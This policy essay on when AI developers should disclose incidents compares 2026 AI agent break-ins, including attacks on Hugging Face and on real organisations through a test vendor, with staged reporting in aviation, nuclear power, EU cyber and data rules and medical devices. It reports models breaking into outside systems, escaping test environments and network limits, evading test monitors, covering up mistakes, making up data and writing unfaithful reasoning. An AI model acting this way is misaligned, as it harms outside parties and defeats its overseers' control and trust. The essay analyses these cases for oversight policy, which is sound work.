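Deciding whether to warn other operators is harder, because everyone running the same product is at risk but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass such warnings to vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). They also want clear confidentiality rules for whatever developers report, which would address most of the concern about telling a regulator.

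### Responders' time

During an active incident, only a few engineers may understand the systems involved. If they have to brief lawyers, answer a regulator's questions and check a press statement, they have less time to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena accept this point, though they favour much wider compulsory reporting. Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, they would require only a simple notice, followed by a fuller report afterwards. They would reserve fast reporting for a small number of the most severe incidents, and suggest that even events like the Hugging Face break-in may allow more time.

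In several of the 2026 cases, however, there was no activity left to contain. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip and OpenAI found the Medicare breach weeks after the agents had finished. Sending notices competed for the engineers' attention with searching the remaining logs. That is a real burden for a company with more than 100 organisations to inform, but it could still send each one a few lines as soon as it confirmed that case. A notice can also save work, as when Hugging Face's reply helped OpenAI identify the agents.

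Involving lawyers also takes time. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they often had to send requests for information through counsel, and one said that privilege "slows communications at every level". Another worried that short-lived evidence might be gone before the lawyers had finished. Delaying notice so that lawyers can supervise the inquiry may therefore not reduce the burden on a company's responders.

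The securities filings suggest that short deadlines are workable. Debevoise found that half of the companies filed within 4.5 business days of detecting the incident, though its review doesn't examine whether filing that quickly hurt containment. The argument that disclosure takes up responders' time is strongest against long regulatory forms and public briefings. It has some force against detailed technical warnings to other operators, and very little against a phone call to the affected party.

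### Lawsuits and legal privilege

American law shields two kinds of material from a company's opponents in court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A company can waive, or lose, either protection by showing the material to outsiders.

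Lawyers have a respectable argument for guarding these protections. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* explains that privilege exists so that people will speak candidly. If engineers expect an opposing lawyer to read their notes aloud in court, they will write less, and their company will learn less from the incident. Hoefer sees the same difficulty in AI incident reports, because an honest account of which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew would help other developers but could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

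OpenAI already faces lawsuits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading consumers about how safely it tested its models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. LASST, an advocacy group, has also sued under the state's anti-hacking law. Hugging Face is not involved in that case, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*.

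Companies cannot count on keeping an investigator's report secret. A court made the bank Capital One hand over an outside firm's report on a breach because it found the firm would have written a similar report without a lawsuit, according to National Law Review's *Dicey Application of Legal Privilege in Data Cases*. The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute even though its outside lawyers had directed the investigation, according to Alston & Bird (2021). Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* argues that, in more recent decisions, some courts have grown sceptical of claims that such reports are privileged.

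Many lawyers have responded by avoiding written reports. Of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, none always encouraged a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than one time in twenty, because it would have to set out every mistake the client had made. Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, so the reports that exist give too favorable a picture of how breaches happen.

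A company's lawyers may tell investigators not to write a final report, which undermines the legal case for investigating first. A preliminary notice with dates and affected systems contains few admissions. The final report contains far more, so a company worried about lawsuits has more reason to suppress it. People who agree to wait for the root cause may therefore never get the report.

OpenAI's long final report gave critics new material, including earlier warnings that the company's July notice had not mentioned. The security company IANS quotes two of its advisers in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jake Williams called OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after those warnings "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit thought the report "paints OpenAI in a worse light", though she appreciated that OpenAI published it.

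The risk of waiver is also smaller for a notice that states only facts. Work-product protection does not cover the underlying facts of an incident, as National Law Review notes, so a company can't hide a breach by having lawyers investigate it. A related question arose in a copyright case, where OpenAI said it had deleted two sets of pirated books because it was not using them. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that this explanation, among other things, had waived privilege over its lawyers' communications about the deletion. A district judge set the ruling aside in full on 6 February 2026, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, partly because stating the reason had revealed no legal advice.

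A cautious lawyer could read that case either way. OpenAI won, but it spent ten weeks facing an order for its in-house lawyers to testify because of a two-word explanation, "non-use". The decision came from one judge in a dispute about books. Courts also disagree on whether private plaintiffs can obtain privileged material that a company has given to a regulator. In 2023, Schwarcz and colleagues identified only two federal statutes that prevented this for certain cybersecurity reports. They propose protecting incident response documents whether or not a lawyer oversees the response, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence.

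Silence also carries legal risks. California is suing OpenAI and accuses it of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that its effort had been "extensive and transparent" and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has tested the allegations.

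Legal risk is the only strong reason against telling affected parties, because they are the most likely to sue and showing work product to an opponent can forfeit its protection. The risk also applies to telling regulators and the public, and less to telling other operators. But waiting mainly protects the developer, often to the disadvantage of the people it has harmed, so legal risk helps explain why companies stay silent but doesn't show that anyone else benefits. The argument about candour concerns everyone, but it is about engineers' internal papers, and a developer can send a factual notice without handing those over.

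### Too many reports

On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Mills's unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that. If developers reported every incident, a regulator's staff could easily miss the next attack on an outside company among thousands of failed attempts to get round a test monitor.

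Many of these events came from something like red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave, and most were not known to have caused harm in the real world. In Anthropic's published tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more. The total therefore depends heavily on how much testing companies do, and it is a poor guide to how many outsiders they have harmed.

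There are far fewer serious cases. California's lawsuit refers to at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. On 16 September, OpenAI announced that it would report misaligned behaviour and described six cases, including models that covered up mistakes and made up data, according to Mother Jones. A regulator could read reports on all of these in a week.

The SEC had a similar problem in 2024, when companies began reporting minor incidents in the section of a form meant for material ones. In May an SEC official asked them to report minor incidents in a different section. Seventeen companies had used the section for material incidents before the request, and nine used it in the rest of the year, while reports in the other section rose from six to 28. Companies kept reporting, and investors could more easily see which incidents mattered.

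Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI developers combine and anonymise incident reports and submit them periodically. For minor events, these summaries could be more useful than individual reports. Hoefer argues that a body of reports can show which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm.

Investigating first would make the volume problem worse. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying part of one incident. Nobody could give ten thousand events that much attention, so somebody has to sort them by severity before anyone knows their causes. A developer that sorts them alone may set aside an event that outsiders would want to know about, as OpenAI seems to have done with the German wiki.

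The volume of disclosures is a serious problem for regulators and for other operators who subscribe to warnings, and it affects the public if constant announcements make people stop paying attention. It isn't a problem for affected parties such as the wiki's moderator, who would have received one email.

### Attackers and police

Police sometimes want a hacked company to stay quiet while they follow the intruder. A public notice could prompt the intruder to destroy evidence, move to another machine or do the worst damage immediately. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) also warn that pressure to disclose can victimise hacked companies a second time. Jenkins reports that some extortionists have tried to exploit disclosure rules by telling the SEC that their victims had failed to report an attack, hoping the publicity would make the victims pay. The tactic failed each time but produced more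 than 40 news articles.

Most of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 involved no human intruder whom disclosure could alert. The agent belonged to the developer, which could switch it off. Disclosure calls for some care while agents are still running, since those on the German wiki noticed the moderator's deletions and made backups. But a developer can stop a run without knowing why it went wrong.

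The risk of alerting a suspect is a reason for delay, as in other investigations, when a person has stolen a model or planted instructions for an agent to follow. Early on, a developer may not know whether that has happened. Even if it has, the risk is mainly a reason to delay telling the public. It could also justify delaying notice to other operators, or to an affected party if one of that party's employees is a suspect. It doesn't justify keeping the police or a regulator uninformed, since they can't request a delay in a case they haven't heard about.

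### Where an investigation stops

All six reasons depend on the investigation reaching an end. A rule to disclose once the root cause is known works only if somebody knows it at some point, and several accident researchers doubt that such a point exists.

Richard Cook, a physician, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that systems such as hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so an accident needs several faults at once. He thought people single out one fault because of a social need to blame something specific.

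Sidney Dekker, who writes about human error, describes a root cause as simply the place where people stop looking. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that investigators work backwards from the accident and may stop at an event because it is familiar, because it broke a rule, because they know how to prevent it, or because the evidence runs out. These reasons depend on the investigators and the information available to them, so another team could stop somewhere else.

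John Allspaw, a software engineer, applied the argument to computer failures in *The Infinite Hows* (2014). He criticised the "five whys", a popular method in which investigators ask why something happened, then ask why again about each answer. The method follows a single line of causes and often ends with a person to blame. Allspaw preferred to ask how the event had been possible, which tends to reveal several conditions.

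The Hugging Face break-in fits this description. The agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and the software around them had flaws. Staff had seen warnings, and OpenAI had restarted the tests. According to IANS, OpenAI also admitted that its internal tests did not have the same safeguards as its public products. Three explanations of the incident differ in focus but could all be true. The METR investigators concentrated on the agents' beliefs about the scorer, Williams on the missing monitoring, and Bonta on a company culture that he says puts growth before safety.

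They would also produce very different disclosure dates. OpenAI knew about the software flaws in July, published its account of the missed warnings on 26 August, and may still be arguing about its culture in court years from now. If a developer had to disclose only once it knew the root cause, it could choose the date by choosing where to stop investigating.

Investigators regularly finish with a list of contributing causes that other people find useful, so the critique goes too far if taken to mean that no investigation can ever close. Such a list is worth publishing, but completing it is a poor trigger for a deadline because somebody can always add to it.

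### Why AI makes it harder

Investigators can ask a pilot or a nurse what they were thinking, but with an AI agent they have its actions and, for many models, the reasoning it wrote before acting. That reasoning is not always a faithful record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that the written reasoning includes what caused the behaviour. METR and OpenAI had thousands of messages to read and still gave different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

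Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make reporting depend on whether a model used deception. Deception is hard to define when it involves an agent's intentions, and establishing whether it occurred may require the information that a report would provide.

Repeating the event may not confirm the cause either. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also reacting to one another's messages, so a small change in one message could have altered what the others did. The outside systems have changed too, and Hugging Face can't reasonably be asked to restore its old weaknesses. A rerun in which the agents behave well therefore doesn't show that the proposed cause was wrong.

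AI investigators can run a saved model hundreds of times in a simulation, change one condition, and measure how often the behaviour appears, which nobody can do with a pilot. These tests can show that impossible tasks make break-ins more likely, but they can't establish why particular agents acted as they did on a particular night in July.

### Questions with an answer

A developer can still quickly settle narrower questions, such as which safeguards worked and which failed. On 20 September an OpenAI model got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shut-off then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating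 tens of thousands of AI security*. OpenAI had established these facts within about a week, without having to explain why the model had contacted a chatbot.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that they think OpenAI should answer about the Hugging Face incident, and some will take longer to answer than others. Logs can show how long the agents went undetected, how quickly OpenAI alerted the people affected, and whether any harm is continuing. It takes longer to judge whether the same behaviour is likely to appear outside a test, or how hard the agents' environment was to escape, and the answers may remain in dispute.

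The narrower questions also matter most to people who have to act. An affected party needs to know what the agent reached and whether it has stopped. Another laboratory that hears about the failed shut-off can test its own immediately. Leveson's warning still applies, because a developer that finds a broken switch may repair it and stop investigating, leaving in place the training setup that made the switch necessary. So an answer about one safeguard is enough for a preliminary notice but not for a final report.

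## How do other hazardous industries order the steps?

Airlines, nuclear plants, hacked companies and makers of medical devices also have to decide how much to find out before they warn anyone. Their regulators mostly require them to report in stages, with a preliminary notice first, then updates, then a final report on causes. Deadlines are counted from a trigger, which is either the event itself or the point at which the organization knows enough about it.

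| System | Trigger | First notice | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: ICAO Annex 13 | An accident or a serious incident | As fast as possible | Preliminary report within 30 days, final report within 12 months if possible | Other countries involved and ICAO, then the public |
| US nuclear power: 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 | A declared emergency or a listed plant event | 1, 4 or 8 hours, by telephone | Written report within 60 days of discovery | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
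| EU cybersecurity: NIS2, Article 23 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, with a fuller notification by 72 hours | Final report one month after the fuller notification | National response team or authority |
| EU personal data: GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Missing details in phases, no fixed final date | Data protection authority |
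| US medical devices: 21 CFR Part 803 | Information suggesting that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could do so if repeated | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent | New information within 30 calendar days of receiving it | Food and Drug Administration |

A company can meet any of the first-notice deadlines without knowing why the event happened. The deadlines differ so much partly because some dangers develop faster than others. A reactor emergency can worsen within the hour, while the maker of a faulty implant often learns of the problem from a hospital weeks after the operation.

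### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries that registered, operate, designed and built it. The notice has 13 items, including the number of dead and the telephone number of the chief investigator. The sender fills in whatever is readily available, and dispatch "shall not be delayed due to the lack of complete information". The sender then supplies the missing details as soon as possible.

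In aviation, the preliminary report is due within 30 days, or sooner if it contains something that directly affects safety. It goes to the other countries involved and to ICAO, and the investigating country may mark it confidential, according to ICAO's fact sheet *Accident Investigation*. For accidents that attract a lot of public attention, Annex 13 recommends releasing facts within days and publishing a preliminary report within 30 days, partly to keep the information in circulation as accurate as possible. If investigators stay silent for fear of error, people who know less will still talk about the crash.

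The final report should appear within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the country must publish an interim statement on each anniversary. The investigators determine the causes only "if possible", and they may list contributing factors instead. They must reopen the case if significant new evidence turns up. These rules deal fairly well with the problem that nobody can say where a root-cause investigation ends, because the investigators can stop and publish what they have, then resume if they need to.

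At any stage, they must also recommend preventive action that they think is urgent, and a country that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do.

Annex 13 keeps all of this separate from assigning blame. The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and an authority independent of the aviation regulator conducts it. Courts and disciplinary bodies must run their own proceedings. Investigators may not normally release witness statements, cockpit recordings or their own draft analysis for other uses, but a national authority can override that protection if it decides disclosure matters more.

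Manufacturers' and airlines' experts can join the investigation as advisers, but they may not reveal its progress or findings unless the investigating country agrees. A drawback of this arrangement is that everyone else may have to wait if that country is slow.

Many countries are slow to publish final reports on air accidents. CAPA's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* cites the airline association IATA's figure that only 48 per cent of accidents since 2018 had a published final report. Some of the accidents were presumably too recent to have one, but that can't account for most of the gap. If airlines relied on final reports alone, they would have learned nothing official from about half of these accidents. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues that an unpublished report may be a safety failure in itself, because manufacturers and operators can't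 act on recommendations they never see. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) adopted new standards to stop governments from halting or compromising investigations, which apply from November 2028.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants report events by telephone first and in writing later. Under *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), a plant that declares an emergency must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour, immediately after notifying state or local agencies. Plants must report less serious events within one, four or eight hours.

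If it has not declared an emergency, a nuclear plant has eight hours to report serious damage to its safety barriers. It has only four to report a safety matter on which it plans a press release. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance, the agency wants immediate reports either because it may have to act or because the public is worried and will ask it questions. The deadline therefore depends on what the recipient must do with the news, as well as on how bad the event is.

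During an event, the nuclear rule also requires the plant to report immediately any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so the lack of an explanation is itself a reason to report. OpenAI's staff had roughly this kind of information weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

A nuclear plant must submit its written report within 60 days of discovering an event. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to include a narrative, any similar events at the plant, planned corrections and, "if known", the cause of each failure. The NRC can demand a supplement if the case is complicated. A plant that discovers an event late generally still has to report it if it happened within the previous three years.

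The public also hears early, because the NRC usually posts the telephone notices on its website by the next business day, according to *Proposed Rule*, a staff paper to the agency's commissioners (Furstenau, 2024).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has trimmed this system since setting it up in 1983. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports on events with little or no safety significance and gave plants 60 days instead of 30 to submit the written report. In 2018 the industry asked the agency to drop every requirement for immediate notice of non-emergency events. NRC staff proposed dropping six of these requirements, including the one about press releases, and estimated a net benefit of about $4 million over the lifetime of the change. One employee formally objected that the change would make the NRC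 less open and shift the work to its inspectors at the plants. All six requirements were still in the rule in July 2026.

NRC staff could argue about particular notices because the agency had received them for decades and knew which ones it used. An AI regulator would at first have to guess which ones it would use. It could reasonably require too many kinds of report and drop some later, since it can't learn anything from reports it never asked for.

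### Awareness and suspicion

NIS2 is a European Union directive on cybersecurity that covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, an organisation only has to send an early warning stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. By 72 hours, it must add a first assessment of severity and impact.

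The final report, due a month after that, has to describe the threat or root cause that is likely to have triggered the incident, so a probable cause is enough. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of ending its response.

NIS2 also requires the national team that receives an early warning to respond, where possible within 24 hours, and to give advice if the organisation asks for it. Under the directive, notifying does not by itself increase an organisation's liability. Both provisions make early notification more attractive to a company whose lawyers would prefer it to wait.

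The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a single 72-hour limit for telling the authority about a breach of personal data. A company that misses it has to explain the delay. Article 33 allows the company to provide the information in phases. The company must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures it is taking, but not the cause. Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people whose data is involved, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

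The rule's weak point is that the time limit starts only when a company becomes "aware" of a breach. European data protection authorities interpret this as a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation before the time limit starts, but only to establish whether a breach occurred. A company that wants more time therefore has an incentive to stay uncertain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk breaches.

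American medical device rules require a manufacturer to report when information "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer doesn't have to be convinced that it did, and the report is not an admission that the device was at fault. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report, but only five working days once it knows that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

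The manufacturer is supposed to look into the cause during the 30 days. If it can't complete the form, it has to say what is missing and why, then send the rest when it arrives. Of the five systems, this one comes closest to investigating first, but it still has a fixed deadline and an exception for urgent cases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Staged reporting worked roughly as intended after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, but a second 737 MAX crashed four months later. The first plane, Lion Air flight 610, fell into the Java Sea on 29 October shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The model had entered service the year before.

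Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive the next day. The cockpit voice recorder stayed on the seabed until January. Boeing and the FAA warned that a false reading from a sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air could make the aircraft repeatedly push its own nose down. They told pilots to respond by cutting power to the motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail.

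Neither document named the software that did this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), or explained what it was for. Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual, so many pilots first learned of it when Boeing sent airlines another message on 10 November.

Indonesia's investigators published their preliminary report on 28 November, 30 days after the crash. It showed that the automatic system and the pilots had worked against each other until the end. It also revealed that a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening, and had saved it by cutting the power to the motor. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither this nor the stall warning that had sounded for most of the flight.

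On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading set off MCAS. All 157 people on board died. Flight data indicated that the crew had cut the power, as the directive advised, but could not then turn the tail's trim wheel by hand. The aircraft's high speed made the wheel much harder to move. The crew appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

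More complete findings, though still partial, were available during those four months. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to the fault and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a software fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later.

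It is unclear whether publishing the simulator test and the FAA's estimate would have saved the second aircraft. Pilots who knew about the test might have demanded simulator practice, which the bulletin did not require, and might have learned to slow down before turning the wheel. The estimate would have been more useful to airlines and foreign regulators, which could ground the aircraft. But it was rough, and the FAA believed its directive had reduced the risk enough to give Boeing time to finish new software. Other regulators might have accepted that judgment, since none grounded the fleet after the first crash.

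Boeing could have provided the missing information without waiting for the root-cause investigation, because it knew how its software worked and nothing in Annex 13 prevented it from describing its own product. More seriously, the bulletin gave pilots a procedure but gave no indication of how confident anyone was that an ordinary crew could carry it out in time. Readers could easily conclude that the problem was under control. An AI developer that announces an incident together with a fix could create the same impression.

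Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before either crash investigation was finished. China did so the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, and the FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site that linked the accident to the earlier Lion Air crash in Indonesia. Waiting for a final report would have been worse, because the first one appeared more than seven months after the second crash. That was Indonesia's report of 25 October 2019, which listed nine contributing factors. Ethiopia's final report came in December 2022, and American and French investigators disputed parts of it.

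### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation's best-known system for reporting near misses was created after one airline's warning did not reach the others. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

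The FAA set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received roughly two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

At least two analysts read each new report, normally within three working days. If a report describes a hazard that may still exist, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA can alert the airport, the manufacturer or the FAA. NASA removes the names but doesn't investigate or verify the report first, leaving the recipient to find out whether the hazard is real.

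The protection from penalties is narrower than its reputation suggests. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them, but it can still act on evidence from elsewhere. If it finds a violation that way, it records the violation and waives the fine or suspension, provided that the person:

- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- did not break the rule deliberately;
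- was not involved in an accident or a crime, and did not lack the competence to fly;
- has had no other violation in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached. The penalty waiver covers honest mistakes that did no serious harm, which would otherwise go unreported.

It protects individuals, while most proposals for AI concern companies. An engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely may worry more about their employer than about a regulator. A confidential channel outside the company would let that engineer report partial facts when a manager thinks the test can continue.

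### Does reporting reduce harm?

It is hard to prove that incident reporting improves safety. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but airlines also acquired better engines, collision warnings and training over the same period. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of safety either, because it rises when people trust the reporting system. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers legal protection in 2001, their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

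Hospitals copied the aviation model, and researchers have studied the results more closely in hospitals than in aviation. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures in response to reports, but little evidence that patients fared better or that managers dealt with deeper causes.

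The evidence for telling affected people is somewhat better. American states passed laws on data-breach notices at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states before and after. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The effect is modest, but the measure cost little and required no account of the cause. Neither study tested fast notices against slow ones, so whether 24 hours is better than 72 remains a matter of judgement.

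### What AI lacks

AI has no permanent investigator like an air accident authority, whose staff, legal powers and right to all the evidence are in place before a crash happens. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's invitation, and another developer could decline to invite anyone.

AI also has no standard equivalent of the flight recorder. Airliners carry recorders built to shared standards, and under Annex 13 a country that lacks the equipment to read one can use another country's equipment. AI developers often have more detailed records, but each company decides what to log, in what format and for how long.

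The categories of AI incidents are also unsettled, and the American definition of a control incident is only weeks old. Aviation took a long time to develop its own definitions. Its first accident rules, ICAO's Annex 13, date from 1951, but countries began investigating near misses under them only in the 1990s, according to *30 years of investigating serious incidents* (2024) by Britain's AAIB. ICAO calls these near misses serious incidents and notes that they differ from accidents "only in the result". It extended Annex 13 to certain remotely piloted aircraft on 26 November 2026.

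Without an independent investigator or a common recorder, outsiders have less reason to trust a developer's final report. A preliminary notice needs neither, because it only passes on what the developer has already found. But staff do need to know which events to report, or they will decide case by case, under pressure to keep a test running. A regulator could start with a short list of easily recognised events, as the NRC does with its named safety systems. An agent entering an outside organisation's computer without permission would be an obvious first entry, because an engineer can recognise it from the logs without working out what the agent intended.

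## How soon should other operators be told?

When two companies use the same supplier, a fault that caused an incident at one may still be present at the other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in this position in July 2026, having all hired Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests unreleased models for hacking ability. In a typical test, the model has to break into a made-up company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The network was supposed to be sealed, but some test machines were connected to the internet, and models from all four developers got into the systems of real organisations.

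Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's models carry out the earliest known break-ins |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies |
| Not published | Models from OpenAI and Meta break into outside systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops all its hacking tests the same day |
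| 24 July | Anthropic has identified its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the three organisations, but fails to reach one |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case after a press report |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
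| 18 September | Google confirms its case after a press report |

### What Irregular and its clients knew

Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the last week of July. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and it found all three of its own within two days. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

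Somebody at Irregular may have known that the machines were online without knowing that a client believed the opposite. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, and had told its models that they had no internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports him saying that nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests, and that the company corrected this the same day.

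Once Anthropic had told Irregular, the news reached the other clients quickly. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, on 29 July, and mentioned related incidents at other laboratories (OpenAI, 2026). Google heard in late July. Meta has said that Irregular told it, but not when. All three learned of their cases from Irregular, and none has claimed to have found its case first. OpenAI had the strongest reason to search its old tests, because it had just announced a break-in of its own.

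The public got the same information much more slowly. On 30 July an Irregular spokesperson said only that the company was still investigating (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, hours after the news site The Information reported it (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Meta promised a full retrospective "once we have all the facts" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026).

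Irregular published its account on 14 August, but it would have been a poor guide for anyone checking their own tests. Irregular attributed the disclosed cases to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", in which the made-up company's name happened to match a real web domain. But Anthropic had written that its three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved a matching name. A client that had never used that scenario could have read Irregular's post and concluded that its own tests were safe, when it needed to know that the machines were online.

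Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. He also complained that the post had no dates and nothing an outsider could check. The post didn't give the number of incidents either.

Irregular also wrote that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had known about its case for at least two weeks by then and had not commented publicly. Later in the post, Irregular refers to letting "some of the relevant parties" finish their disclosures, which is closer to what happened.

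### Could an earlier warning have prevented a case?

If Anthropic and Irregular are right about when they found out, nobody could have warned Google in April or May, and the failure was one of monitoring. If either company had read the April transcripts at the time and closed the connection, the Gemini break-ins in May would probably not have happened, since Irregular traces the cases to the same environment.

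The four-day delay from Thursday 23 July to Monday 27 July is harder to excuse. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on the Thursday because of its first suspicious transcripts, but it didn't tell Irregular until the Monday. Irregular says it usually completes an evaluation in 48 to 72 hours, so it could have run a whole one for another client over that weekend on machines that Anthropic already suspected. A one-line message on Thursday evening would have been enough for Irregular to disconnect the machines.

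No company has reported a break-in through Irregular during those four days, but OpenAI and Meta have not said when theirs happened, so the published dates don't show whether an earlier call would have prevented one. It probably would not have, because Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, and an evaluation involves thousands of them. At that rate, 5,000 simulations would produce less than half an incident on average.

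The best candidate for a preventable case is a hacking test run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which didn't involve Irregular. AISI started the test on Saturday 25 July, the day after Anthropic had identified its incidents, and gave the agents internet access on purpose. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory went outside the test's limits 19 times before AISI noticed on 28 July. AISI then contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was involved.

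OpenAI reports that AISI saw its own instructions as one possible cause, because they didn't tell the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. Five days after the AISI test began, Anthropic similarly wrote that its model might have stayed offline if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. If Anthropic had told AISI this on the Friday, somebody might have rewritten the instructions. But Anthropic may not have reached that conclusion by then, and AISI would have had to act on it overnight. AISI had also gone ahead with its test four days after the news about Hugging Face, so a general warning hadn't been enough to stop it.

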